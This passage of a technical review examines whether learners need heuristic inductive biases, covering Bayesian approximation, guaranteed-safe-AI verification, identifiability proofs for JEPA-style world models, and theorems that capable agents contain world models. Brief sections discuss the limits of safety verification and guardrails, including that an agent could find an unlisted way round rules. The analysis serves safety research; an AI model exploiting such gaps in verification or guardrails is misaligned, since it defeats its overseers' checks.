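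The most extreme case comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short key into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin tosses. With unlimited time, a learner could describe a million such bits using the generator's short program and a key of perhaps 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe, nearly every bit counts as random for a learner restricted to fast methods, and there is almost no structure to learn. So even a perfect prior can be useless to a learner without enough computing time.

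Limiting a learner's computing time can also increase how much structure it has to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and small patterns emerge that move across the grid and collide. A learner with unlimited time would need only the rules, which it could apply to every cell. A learner with less time does better to learn the kinds of pattern and how each behaves, even though this takes a longer program than the rules.

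This gives the argument's first premise a different kind of support. The learner uses abstract objects because it has too little computing time, and more data would not remove the need. The definition is also principled, because it specifies exactly which model is best for a given time limit. But Finzi and colleagues call a direct search over programs for that model intractable and use neural networks instead, so they measure upper bounds and proxies for the quantities they define.

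### Training a network to approximate Bayes' rule

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a design that explicitly aims to perform Bayesian inference. The system would have no goals of its own. One part would propose theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The system could also serve as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI.

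Averaging matters most when theories disagree. If a theory with 90% probability implies that a drug is safe and one with 10% probability implies that it is deadly, averaging gives a 10% chance of death, while keeping only the most probable theory gives zero.

Bayes' rule is hard to compute because its denominator is a sum over every theory. In 2021, Bengio's group introduced generative flow networks, which avoid calculating this sum. In the cough example, the prior times the likelihood was 0.40 for a cold and 0.09 for lung cancer, so a cold is about 4.4 times as probable as cancer, whatever the sum is. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities have the right ratios. If every ratio is right, the network's probabilities equal the posterior exactly.

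But training can correct the ratios only for theories that the network has tried. If it never proposes the theory on which the drug is deadly, its estimate of the danger may be badly wrong even if all the ratios it checks are right. This is the same problem as with the discarded model. With more computing time, the network is more likely to find the missing theory, but a small training error does not prove that nothing is missing. Results like Dagum and Luby's also give little hope of a bound that would hold for every question and still allow quick answers.

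This approximation has a precise target, but in general no one has proved a limit on its error. Even a perfect version would be correct only relative to its prior and the language in which its theories are expressed, so it would still need an inductive bias.

### Guarantees that depend on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Bengio, proposes a framework for proving that an AI system meets a safety specification. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof may concern a probability, for example that the chance of serious harm is below one in a million. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding a programme led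 by Dalrymple to develop the approach.

Such a proof can be flawless and still leave most of the risk untouched:

real risk ≤ risk proved within the model + chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters

If the first term is one in a million and the second is one in a hundred, the total is about one in a hundred. A better proof that reduced the first term to one in a billion would barely change the total. Someone has to justify the second term separately, because the verifier only compares the system with the model.

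*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) raised this difficulty years before the framework appeared. The paper first proves a different limit, that no general procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always follow a given set of rules. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) derives from Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. For any program, one can build an agent that first runs the program and behaves well only after it finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether such an agent behaves well could also tell whether any given program stops, so no such procedure can exist.

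This limit is only a small problem for guaranteed safe AI, because engineers can choose a system they can prove things about. Jilk grants that an agent that never acts is easy to verify, and describes a more useful option, a filter that blocks any action that breaks the rules. Engineers would have to verify the filter only once, no matter how much the agent behind it learned.

Jilk's objection to the world model is harder to answer. People care about the consequences of actions, and rules about actions can secure good consequences only if the model that links them is right. Yet even physics and chemistry are incomplete, chaotic systems allow only limited prediction, and models of human psychology are much worse. If the rule "never kill a human" is specified as a list of forbidden ways to kill, the list will always leave some out, and an agent with a reason to kill would find one of them.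 If the rule instead forbids causing a death, someone has to define "cause". Jilk thinks systems that reason with abstract symbols make proof manageable by leaving these problems out, so the proof covers the agent's intentions but not the consequences of its actions.

A defender of guaranteed safe AI can reply that an incomplete model may still be safe to rely on, as long as it errs on the side of caution. Suppose a robot arm stops within half a second whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres of the area it can reach. It cannot hit anyone who moves at 3 metres a second or less, and proving this doesn't require predicting where people will go. The model leaves out nearly everything about them, but it does assume a top speed, which someone on a scooter could exceed.

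Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible because people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can produce will capture. But an AGI would not need to capture it completely. People act sensibly in the same surroundings with very incomplete models, and Finzi and colleagues point out that a learner can often predict the overall pattern of a chaotic system even when it cannot predict the system's exact state.

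Jilk draws the more modest conclusion that people should stop talking about certainty. That still allows guarantees with stated conditions, which suit the robot arm well because engineers can inspect its model and measure how fast people move in the building. An AGI would have to work in places nobody had modelled in advance, so it would need to build new models itself, perhaps faster than people could check them. Any guarantee would then depend on how it chose among the models that fit its data.

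## Proofs of when data determine the hidden structure of the world

A learner would not have to choose among models if its data fitted only one. The latent variables behind the observations are identifiable if unlimited ideal data would determine them, up to stated symmetries. Where they are identifiable, the argument's second premise, that the data always fit many models, is false.

Suppose a camera films a lamp that slides along a rail and varies in brightness. Position and brightness are the latent variables, and every image depends on both. A learner sees only the images and describes each one with two numbers. It cannot know that we list position first or measure it from the left, so swapping the numbers or reversing a sign does no harm. Mixing them does. Suppose we measure both latents in standard units and the learner reports

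u = (position + brightness) ÷ √2 and v = (position − brightness) ÷ √2

These numbers contain all the information, but a controller that changed only u would move the lamp and brighten it at the same time.

Whether a learner can detect the mixture from the data depends on how the latents vary. If position and brightness vary independently and evenly between two limits, a plot of many pairs of values fills a square. The mixture rotates the square onto one corner, which the learner can detect. If both latents have Gaussian distributions instead, the plot is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the learner can't detect the mixture. Independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, uses this difference. It can undo any mixing by weighted sums as long as no more than one of the latents is Gaussian.

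### Why images alone are not enough

A camera combines latents in more complicated ways than weighted sums. In 1999 Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that if the mixing can take any form, the data generally no longer determine the latents. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) contains a related theorem about disentangled representations, in which each number follows a single latent. Any two or more independent latents with a smooth enough distribution can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new number depends on every latent, yet the new numbers have exactly the same distribution as the latents.

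We can build such a scrambling for the square by stretching each scale so that the even spread becomes a bell curve, rotating the resulting round cloud by 45 degrees, and then undoing the stretching. A lamp 84% of the way along the rail at medium brightness starts at (0.84, 0.50). In bell-curve units that is (1, 0), rotating it gives (0.71, 0.71), and undoing the stretching gives (0.76, 0.76). If we do this for every image, the points fill the square as evenly as before.

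The same images could therefore come from a world whose latents are position and brightness or from one whose latents are the scrambled pair. A learner gets identical data in both worlds, so its representation must be entangled in at least one of them. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the learner needs an inductive bias to select one solution, and that this solution is correct only if the data have a matching structure.

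This does not rule out success in practice, because real images may have the right structure. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 networks, using six methods at six strengths on seven sets of simple images, with 50 random starting points for each combination. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the networks separated the latents. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came down to the random starting point. A network with poor settings and a lucky start often did better than one with good settings and an unlucky start.

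They also found no reliable way to recognise the runs that had succeeded by chance without knowing the true latents. The settings that had worked best on one set of images did at least as well as randomly chosen settings on another set only 59% of the time. The experiment shows that these six methods, which researchers had promoted for this purpose, did not reliably supply the bias that the theorem requires. The result may not extend to other methods, because all six were variants of the variational autoencoder.

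### Structure that removes the ambiguity

Locatello and colleagues suggested looking beyond separate images, for instance to sequences or the effects of a learner's own actions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) lists many later proofs that rely on this kind of extra structure.

Change over time is one source of the extra information needed. Suppose the lamp's position and brightness are both Gaussian, so separate images cannot reveal whether the learner has mixed them into weighted sums. The lamp moves slowly but flickers quickly, so position has a correlation of 0.9 with its value in the previous frame, while brightness has a correlation of only 0.5. If the learner has separated them properly, neither number in one frame correlates with the other number in the next. For the mixed pair u and v, that correlation is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.2, which reveals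 the mixture. If both latents changed at the same speed, the correlation would be zero and the video would not help.

An auxiliary variable is something the learner observes alongside the images, such as the time of day. If brightness varies more at noon than at midnight while position does not, the round cloud becomes an oval at noon, and its long axis points along brightness. Interventions are more direct. Pushing the lamp changes its position but not its brightness, so if both of the learner's numbers change, the learner has mixed position with brightness.

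Each method replaces an assumption about particular contents with one about how the data arise. The timing method assumes that the latents change independently, and the push helps only if it does not change brightness. Rigidity is the corresponding assumption in Ullman's theorem about moving points.

### Joint-embedding networks without the usual tricks

Until 2026, no such proof covered JEPAs, networks that learn by predicting one summary from another. Older networks often learn by rebuilding the image from its summary, which forces the summary to keep enough detail. A JEPA can leave out irrelevant detail because it does not have to account for every pixel, but its summaries can collapse. When the collapse is only partial, the summaries still vary, but in just a few directions.

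Balestriero and LeCun compare the search for safeguards to Whac-A-Mole. Some methods push the summaries of different images apart, and others rescale them so that their components vary equally and independently. In designs that relied on a teacher copy of the network, removing both the teacher copy and the extra prediction network left accuracy at chance.

LeJEPA replaces these tricks with a single term called SIGReg. The computer projects the cloud of summaries onto a random line, measures how far the result differs from a bell curve, and repeats this for many lines. A theorem guarantees that if the projections onto all possible lines match the bell curve, the cloud is the round Gaussian that the method aims for. Collapsed summaries fail this test because they project to a single point on every line.

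No computer can check every line, so the program samples about a thousand new ones at each training step. In the statistical theory, the test uses the worst result among the lines, but the program uses the average because training works better that way. Both are approximation shortcuts, and the second is close to a training trick. They seem mild, because Balestriero and LeCun prove bounds on the sampling error and find that accuracy hardly depends on the number of lines.

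The choice of views matters much more. In one test, a network that received four crops of each image reached 53% accuracy on ImageNet with one large crop and three small ones, and 72% with two of each. The theory does not determine which crops to use. A slowly averaged copy of the network still improves some models slightly, although they no longer need it to avoid collapse.

The trained networks also don't quite match the theory. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, show that SIGReg does not reach its Gaussian target in practice. They argue that it should not, because the target conflicts with the other half of the training objective. In a Gaussian cloud, a summary's distance from the centre is independent of its direction, but training two views of an image to agree makes distance and direction dependent on each other. Their replacement controls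 distance and direction separately without requiring them to be independent. So LeJEPA's success is good evidence that the old tricks are unnecessary, but weaker evidence that it works because of its Gaussian target.

### A small world model that plans

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., March 2026) extends the method to a system that predicts the consequences of actions. One network turns each video frame into a summary of 192 numbers. A second predicts the next summary from recent summaries and actions. The training objective has two terms, the prediction error and SIGReg. To plan, the system predicts the results of many sequences of actions, keeps those predicted to end closest to a picture of the goal, and repeats the search around them.

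LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as a model built on a large pretrained vision network. Its objective has one adjustable weight, while PLDM, the only earlier system that learned in the same way from raw pixels, had seven terms and six adjustable weights. On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a block into position, LeWorldModel had an 18% higher success rate than PLDM.

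The summaries also contain physical information. On Push-T, a linear readout of the block's location correlated with the true location at 0.99, and a readout of its angle correlated with the true angle at 0.90. The model's prediction error jumped when an object suddenly moved to a random place, but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour.

It did worse than both rivals in the easiest environment, where an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that a world with so little variety is hard to represent with a Gaussian distribution in 192 dimensions. If they are right, a regulariser designed to be neutral about later tasks still suits some worlds better than others.

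Some of the engineering also remains. The designers initially set the connections that carry the actions to zero "to stabilize training", and they add a projection step because the vision network's usual last layer would interfere with SIGReg. Both fit the definition of a training trick, though neither is one of the old defences against collapse.

### When the summaries must match the world

Klindt and colleagues proved the missing identifiability result for LeJEPA in May 2026. They consider pairs of views, such as two nearby frames of a video, and make three assumptions about the latents behind them:

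1. The latents are independent of one another, and each changes independently of the rest.
2. Both views have the same overall distribution of latents.
3. Each latent's new value is some function of its old value plus random noise, and the noise does not depend on the old value.

The first theorem adds that the latents are Gaussian and that each shrinks towards its average at the same rate before the noise arrives. In standard units,

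new value = ρ × old value + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. An unknown process, which may be highly nonlinear, turns the latents into images. The learner then minimises the average squared distance between the summaries of the two views, while keeping the summaries in a Gaussian cloud with as many dimensions as there are latents.

If each number in the summary has a variance of 1, it contributes 2 − 2 × (its correlation between the views) to this loss. Minimizing the loss therefore means finding the features that are most correlated between the views, and the theorem depends on which features those are.

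Take a latent with ρ = 0.9. A feature that copies it, or any linear function of it, also has a correlation of 0.9. A feature based on its square has a correlation of only 0.9² = 0.81, and one based on its cube has 0.9³ = 0.729, once we remove the part of each that simpler features already capture. We can split any feature into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts in this way. The parts do not correlate with one another across views, so the feature's correlation is a weighted average. If half of its variance is linear and half is quadratic, it scores

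0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855

| Feature | Correlation between views | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Half linear, half quadratic | 0.855 | 0.29 |
| Quadratic | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Cubic | 0.729 | 0.54 |

Any distortion adds parts with lower correlations, which increases the loss. This proves Theorem 1, that the loss is minimal only when the summary is a rotation of the true latents, possibly with a reflection. The summary then changes over time by the same rule as the latents.

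The pairs of views are essential. One experiment scrambled two Gaussian latents into a spiral that left the cloud of points exactly Gaussian. A learner that checked only the cloud's shape could have accepted the spiral, as the theorem of Locatello and colleagues would suggest, but matching the two views undid the scrambling.

The assumption of equal rates also matters. Suppose one latent has a correlation of 0.9 between views and another has 0.7. The square of the first then has a correlation of 0.81, so it is more predictable than the second latent. A learner that only had to keep its two outputs uncorrelated would do best to output the first latent and its square, and would lose the second latent. A strict Gaussian target would rule out that pair, but trained networks meet the target only approximately.

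### Why the latents have to be Gaussian

Theorem 2 shows that, in the class of worlds defined by the three assumptions, the Gaussian is the only distribution of the latents for which the learner's best summaries are always linear functions of the latents.

The proof treats the changes as a continuous drift with constant noise. Under this assumption, a latent's distribution shows how strongly the latent is pulled back towards its usual range. The latent itself is the most predictable feature only if this pull grows in proportion to the distance from the centre. The slope of the log probability is then also proportional to that distance, so the log probability is a parabola and the distribution is a bell curve.

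Suppose instead that a latent wanders freely between two walls. The most predictable feature is then an S-shaped function of the latent that flattens near each wall. The learner would still order the values correctly but would get the distances between them wrong.

This reverses the usual role of the Gaussian, which is the one case that independent component analysis cannot separate. The reversal is possible because Theorem 1 guarantees only that the learner can undo the nonlinear distortion, not the rotation. The learner might therefore still report u and v instead of position and brightness.

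### Near misses, planning and experiments

Real training never reaches the exact minimum. Theorem 3 limits the damage. If δ is the excess loss and ε measures how far the summary's variances and correlations are from their targets, then some rotation of the latents matches the summary with a total squared error of at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ ÷ (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9, ε = 0 and an excess loss of 0.018, D is 0.1 and the error is at most 0.11, compared with a variance of 1 for each latent. With ρ = 0.99, the same excess loss allows an error of up to 1.74, which guarantees almost nothing in a world with one latent. The bound is weaker because when the views are nearly identical, a distorted summary has almost the same loss as a faithful one.

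Theorem 4 shows that a planner whose cost function does not change under rotation chooses the same actions in the learned space as in the true one, because rotation preserves distances. This assumes that the planner has a correct model of how actions change the latents, which the first three theorems do not cover.

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory in simulations that met its assumptions. When they scrambled up to 2,048 latents, a linear function of the summary recovered more than 99.9% of the latents' variance. With 4,096 latents, recovery fell to 66%, but processing more examples at each training step restored it to 99.9%. The researchers chose a network whose form matched the scrambling so that they could attribute any failure to training.

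They then used images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, a linear function of the true angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the summaries. When the images came from an arm carrying out its tasks, it never explained more than 50%. With consecutive frames, the summaries captured the first joint's angle fairly well but not the second's at all. The arm's normal movements break several assumptions, including the Gaussian distribution and the equal rates, so the experiment does not show which one matters most.

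Because nobody knows the true latents of ordinary photographs, Klindt and colleagues could only test whether a linear readout can recover features that people had labelled, such as an object's pose. LeJEPA averaged 68%, against 59% for DINO, an older method trained on the same images. The theory would predict this result, but a network could score this well without having recovered all the latents.

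### From hidden tricks to stated assumptions

LeJEPA makes a strong case that the old defences against collapse were avoidable. This weakens the claim that training tricks are unavoidable, because those defences were one of its best examples. The inductive biases remain, but many of them are stated explicitly in the 2026 theorems.

Klindt and colleagues call identifiability "always a joint statement" about the world and the learner. The same training objective recovers the latents in one world and distorts them in another. An opponent of the heuristic view can fairly say that the second premise fails in worlds where the objective recovers the latents, since ideal data there determine them up to a rotation, but the learner also needs to know that it is in such a world.

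Klindt and colleagues accept that observations alone cannot show whether the real latents are Gaussian. With separate images, a learner can always stretch an even spread into a bell curve, as with the lamp's square, and attribute the difference to the camera. Klindt and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption because it requires the fewest further assumptions once the average and variance are fixed, and because quantities that add up many small influences tend to be Gaussian. They describe these reasons as "arguments rather than evidence".

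A Gaussian distribution is not sufficient either. For example, a latent could reverse its sign at each step whenever it is within one unit of zero. Its values would keep the same bell-shaped distribution, because the curve is symmetrical, but it would not follow the rule that Theorem 1 requires. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is a modelling choice, but show that it is the only possible rule if Gaussian latents drift continuously with constant noise.

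The robot arm illustrates a further difficulty for an AGI, which would learn partly from its own behaviour. A system pursuing goals visits some states far more often than others, which violates the theorem's conditions even if the physical world would satisfy them. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk. An AGI could set aside time for this in a simulator, but could hardly do it while driving a car.

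### Whether predicting the future is enough

LeWorldModel falls outside the theorem in two ways. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out that the proof requires the summary to contain the same number of values as there are latents, while LeWorldModel uses 192 values for worlds with far fewer latents. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) adds that the proof covers pairs of observations that the learner passively receives, not changes that depend on its actions.

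Experiments suggest that these gaps matter. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a simulated robot arm that moves a cube, then tried to read the robot's physical state from the summaries. The gripper's position was easy to recover, but readouts of its horizontal rotation correlated with the true values at 0.11 at most. When the researchers also trained the summaries to predict the robot's own joint and gripper readings, this correlation rose to 0.98. For the joint angles, a linear readout improved from 0.71 to 0.83. The added training also improved planning.

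Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, found a more serious omission. In their test, the system has to steer a red ball to a target without hitting a white ball that bounces around by itself. Distances between LeWorldModel's summaries correlated at 0.40 with differences in the white ball's position, but at −0.0008 with differences in the red ball's. The summaries varied from image to image, so they had not collapsed, but they left out the one object the system could control. Planning failed as a result. It improved substantially when the researchers also trained the network to output the positions of the important objects.

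These failures occurred under conditions different from the theorem's, so they do not contradict it. They show that a model can have a low prediction error and a varied set of summaries but still represent the world poorly. The remedies add information, and someone has to decide what to add. A robot already has its joint readings, so an AGI with a body could use them without help. In the two-ball test, however, the researchers chose which objects were important.

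Actions might supply the missing structure more generally. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) train a network to infer which action led from one summary to the next. This prevents collapse without a Gaussian target, since identical summaries would not reveal the action. It also biases the model towards things the system can control, so the model would favour the red ball but might lose the white one, which the system has to avoid. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that predictions conditioned on actions can identify individual latents, again under stated assumptions about the world.

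Extra assumptions can also resolve the leftover rotation. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt et al., 2026) describes a household robot that must slide a cup while keeping a nearby knife still. If the robot's summary mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife. The paper assumes that no two latents affect exactly the same set of observed variables, and that their effects do not cancel out in special ways. Suppose the cup affects two pixels and the knife affects two others. The correct description has four links between latents and pixels, while a mixed description has eight, because each mixed number affects all four pixels. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the rotation with the fewest links recovers every latent, up to order and sign. If two latents affected exactly the same pixels, counting links could not separate them.

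## Proofs that a generally capable agent contains a model of its world

A system has to choose a world model only if it needs one. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligence does not need a world model. He held that the world is its own best model, so a machine can look and react instead of keeping a copy of its surroundings. If an AGI could work that way, the argument's first premise would be false.

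*General agents contain world models* explains why two older theorems that seem to count against Brooks do not settle the matter. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, a system's controller must respond to each state in a fixed way. A controller that always does the same thing meets that condition, so the theorem does not establish its supposed conclusion that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if they had beliefs about the world. But those beliefs may be false, so his theorem does not show that the person has learned anything.

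### What the 2025 theorem assumes and proves

The newer theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of steps to complete, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs on a machine, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

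The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, so δ measures its regret. The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside or how engineers trained it. It proves that anyone who knows what the agent would do for each goal can work out every transition probability p with an error of at most

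√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose a robot stands in front of a stiff door. Each push opens it with a probability of 0.7, and the robot can always close it and try again. We want to find that probability just by asking the robot what it would do, so we give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a green button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
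- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

The robot commits itself with its first action. After that it has unlimited time to make its ten pushes, so its best chance of success depends only on k and the door.

| k | Chance of success after green | Chance of success after red |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

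An optimal robot presses red for every k up to 6 and green from 7 onwards. Dividing 7 by the number of pushes gives 0.7. We can get this number from the robot's choice of button alone, without watching it push the door.

A less competent robot may switch at the wrong value of k, but it will be close to the right one. If δ is 0.5, the robot can choose the worse button only when that button gives at least half the better one's chance of success. This is true when k is 6 or 7, but not when it is 5 or 8, so the first green answer comes at 6, 7 or 8, and our estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8.

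More pushes make the estimate more precise. Each push adds two steps to the goal, and the button adds one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. For this door, the theorem gives the following limits on the error, in percentage points:

| Pushes | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 46 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The right-hand column describes a robot that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one. Its choices still reveal the probability accurately at great depth, because with 10,000 pushes the wrong button has almost no chance of success unless k is close to 7,000.

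An agent doesn't have to learn the probabilities of events too rare to affect its goals. For example, an optimal robot with ten pushes would press green for every k whether the door opened once in a hundred pushes or once in a thousand.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues tested a similar procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

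In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) found that simpler questions also work. One can ask the robot to choose between the door opening several times in a row and the door failing once. With our door, three openings in a row have a 34% chance and one failure has a 30% chance, so an optimal robot chooses the openings. Four in a row have only a 24% chance, so it chooses the failure. These two answers alone put the probability that the door opens between 68% and 72%.

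### Why the range of goals matters

The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals are all immediate. To turn on a light at once, an agent needs to know only which of two switches works more often, not how often each works. *General agents contain world models* proves that no useful bounds on the transition probabilities can be derived from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for such goals. Brooks could therefore be right about machines that only react.

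Being good at a single task does not guarantee that an agent contains a full model of its world either. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate that the best policy for one reward carries n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full model of that environment lists 2,000 transition probabilities, so the policy carries less than one bit per probability.

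Agents that must cope with changes to their environment need to know more. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that no other inductive bias can replace a causal model in such an agent if it has to keep its regret low across a large enough set of changes.

Even a perfect list of transition probabilities does not fully determine a world's hidden structure. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an example that can be restated with two buttons and a light. Whichever button someone presses, the light comes on half the time. In one world, a hidden coin toss decides whether the light will come on, and the choice of button makes no difference. In another, the coin toss decides which button will work. If someone presses a button and the light stays off, the other button would have worked in the second world but not in the first. The transition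 probabilities are identical, so an agent could be optimal for every goal in the theorem without knowing which world it is in. This supports the argument's second premise, at least for questions about what would have happened.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

The 2025 proof covers only agents that never act at random. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between the buttons would succeed half the time whatever the value of k, so we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes shows that random choices can prevent us from recovering the probability only if the agent has a high failure rate. If δ is below 0.5, the agent has to favour the better button whenever the difference is large, so we can still recover the probability. But the limit on the error is higher, rising from 4.8 to 7.4 percentage points for our door with 100 pushes and a δ of 0.1.

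Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and it holds even in a world where every state looks the same. An agent there needs knowledge only for its first choice, because it can wander at random until it happens to have pushed the door often enough, and it may not notice that it has achieved its goal.

This works because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in that uniform world could be optimal without knowing anything about it. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The theorem should also be applied to AGI with care, because it shows what a competent agent must contain but not that any learner could become one. Observation could never teach an agent the probabilities in that uniform world, so they would have to come from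 somewhere else, such as its designers.

Nayebi avoids this problem by testing agents on what they can observe. The agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a given observation, and only its average regret has to be low. If the observation has an 80% chance, betting on it wins 80% of the time and betting against it wins 20%. A regret of 3% on such bets therefore means the agent bets against the observation no more than 4% of the time.

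Such an agent also needs memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but a left turn leads to the charger 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. A robot betting on whether a left turn leads to the charger must bet the same way in both if it can't remember which one it entered. If it visits them equally often, it wins half its bets, while a robot that remembers wins 80%.

However, the actual probabilities can't always be recovered from good yes-or-no bets. Nayebi proves that the same bets can be right on every test in two worlds with different probabilities, since "yes" is the right answer whether an event has a 60% or a 90% chance. To recover the probability, one has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. With ten lotteries whose odds are evenly spaced, perfect choices determine the probability to within five percentage points.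 How detailed an agent's model must be therefore depends on the tasks it has to do well.

### When competence covers only some goals

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) objects that no realistic agent is competent everywhere. It considers agents that never act at random and decide only from their goal and the current state. It proves that such an agent, unless it is optimal, will exceed any fixed limit on its failure rate at some depth. Small faults can add up. An agent that is 1% worse than the best agent at a step has only 37% of the best agent's chance of completing that step 100 times, and less than 1% of its chance of completing it 500 times.

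The 2025 theorem still applies at any depth where the agent meets the limit, but Lu and colleagues think it is more useful to look at one transition at a time. If an agent does well on a set of goals that depend only on the door, its choices reveal the door's probability accurately, even if it is bad at everything else. Their limit on the error is also tighter, at 0.67 percentage points in their tests with goals of depth 100, compared with 5.31 for the earlier theorem. But checking that the agent is competent enough requires already knowing the true probability or having a good estimate, so the method can be used to check an agent's knowledge but not to discover facts that nobody else knows.

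Where an agent is not competent, its behaviour doesn't determine a correct model. Lu and colleagues prove that one can always construct a false model in which the same behaviour would be competent. For example, if a robot keeps pushing a jammed door when it could walk round the building, we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it wrongly believes that the door opens easily, or knows that it doesn't and plans badly.

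They illustrate this with an agent that had learned from a limited number of random steps in a maze of 625 positions. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they put these at transitions that had passed their test, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The experiment shows that the test can find the accurate parts of a model. It doesn't show that agents develop models by themselves, because this agent planned with an explicit model that the researchers had built from its experience.

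*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result: an agent that is competent with only some actions must have a model of what those actions do, but need not model the rest. A partial model can be an advantage because it leaves fewer plans to consider. With 20 possible actions there are 3.2 million five-step plans, but with four there are only 1,024.

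They tested this with a language model that planned how to move three blocks together on a simulated table. When the model considered every action, it found no successful plan in the four search attempts allowed. When it first narrowed the actions down to those that seemed possible, it needed 2.75 attempts on average. The researchers had given it written hints, such as that a block can be moved only if nothing is on top of it.

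Narrowing the search in this way is an approximation shortcut, and if it excludes an action that the task requires, the search can never succeed. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the actions it would exclude a small probability and let the program adjust it. They prove that for five-step plans this takes at most about 35 times as many samples as the best possible setting would. This gives the shortcut the kind of guarantee that opponents of the heuristic view ask for, although someone still has to choose which actions to favour.

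### What the theorems leave open

These proofs strongly support the first premise in one respect. An agent that can achieve a wide range of long-term goals must have accurate information about how its actions affect the world. A collection of reactive rules that met the theorem's conditions would, as a whole, contain that information.

The premise is about abstract models, but the theorem's model is a list of transition probabilities. The proof doesn't require the agent to notice that two doors work the same way. An agent could in principle store a separate answer for every goal, and the procedure would still recover an accurate model from it. No real machine could store that many answers, because even a world with two states and two actions has around 10^77 goals of depth two, by Cifuentes's formula. A real agent must therefore compress its knowledge, but it might use many piecemeal rules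 rather than a few general laws. Some trained networks do predict well without a compact model.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model. *General agents contain world models* states that it proves only that the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, encodes a world model. Li and colleagues' definition is stricter than the theorem's because it requires a network to use its representation of the world.

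The proof also doesn't show where the model came from. The paper concludes that a general agent "must have learned" its model, but the proof would also hold if engineers had programmed it in or evolution had produced it. The agent might have built the model with a universal prior, with special assumptions about doors or with a training trick. The theorems therefore support premise 1 but not premise 4, that the assumptions behind the model are heuristic.

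### Where nobody can learn an accurate model

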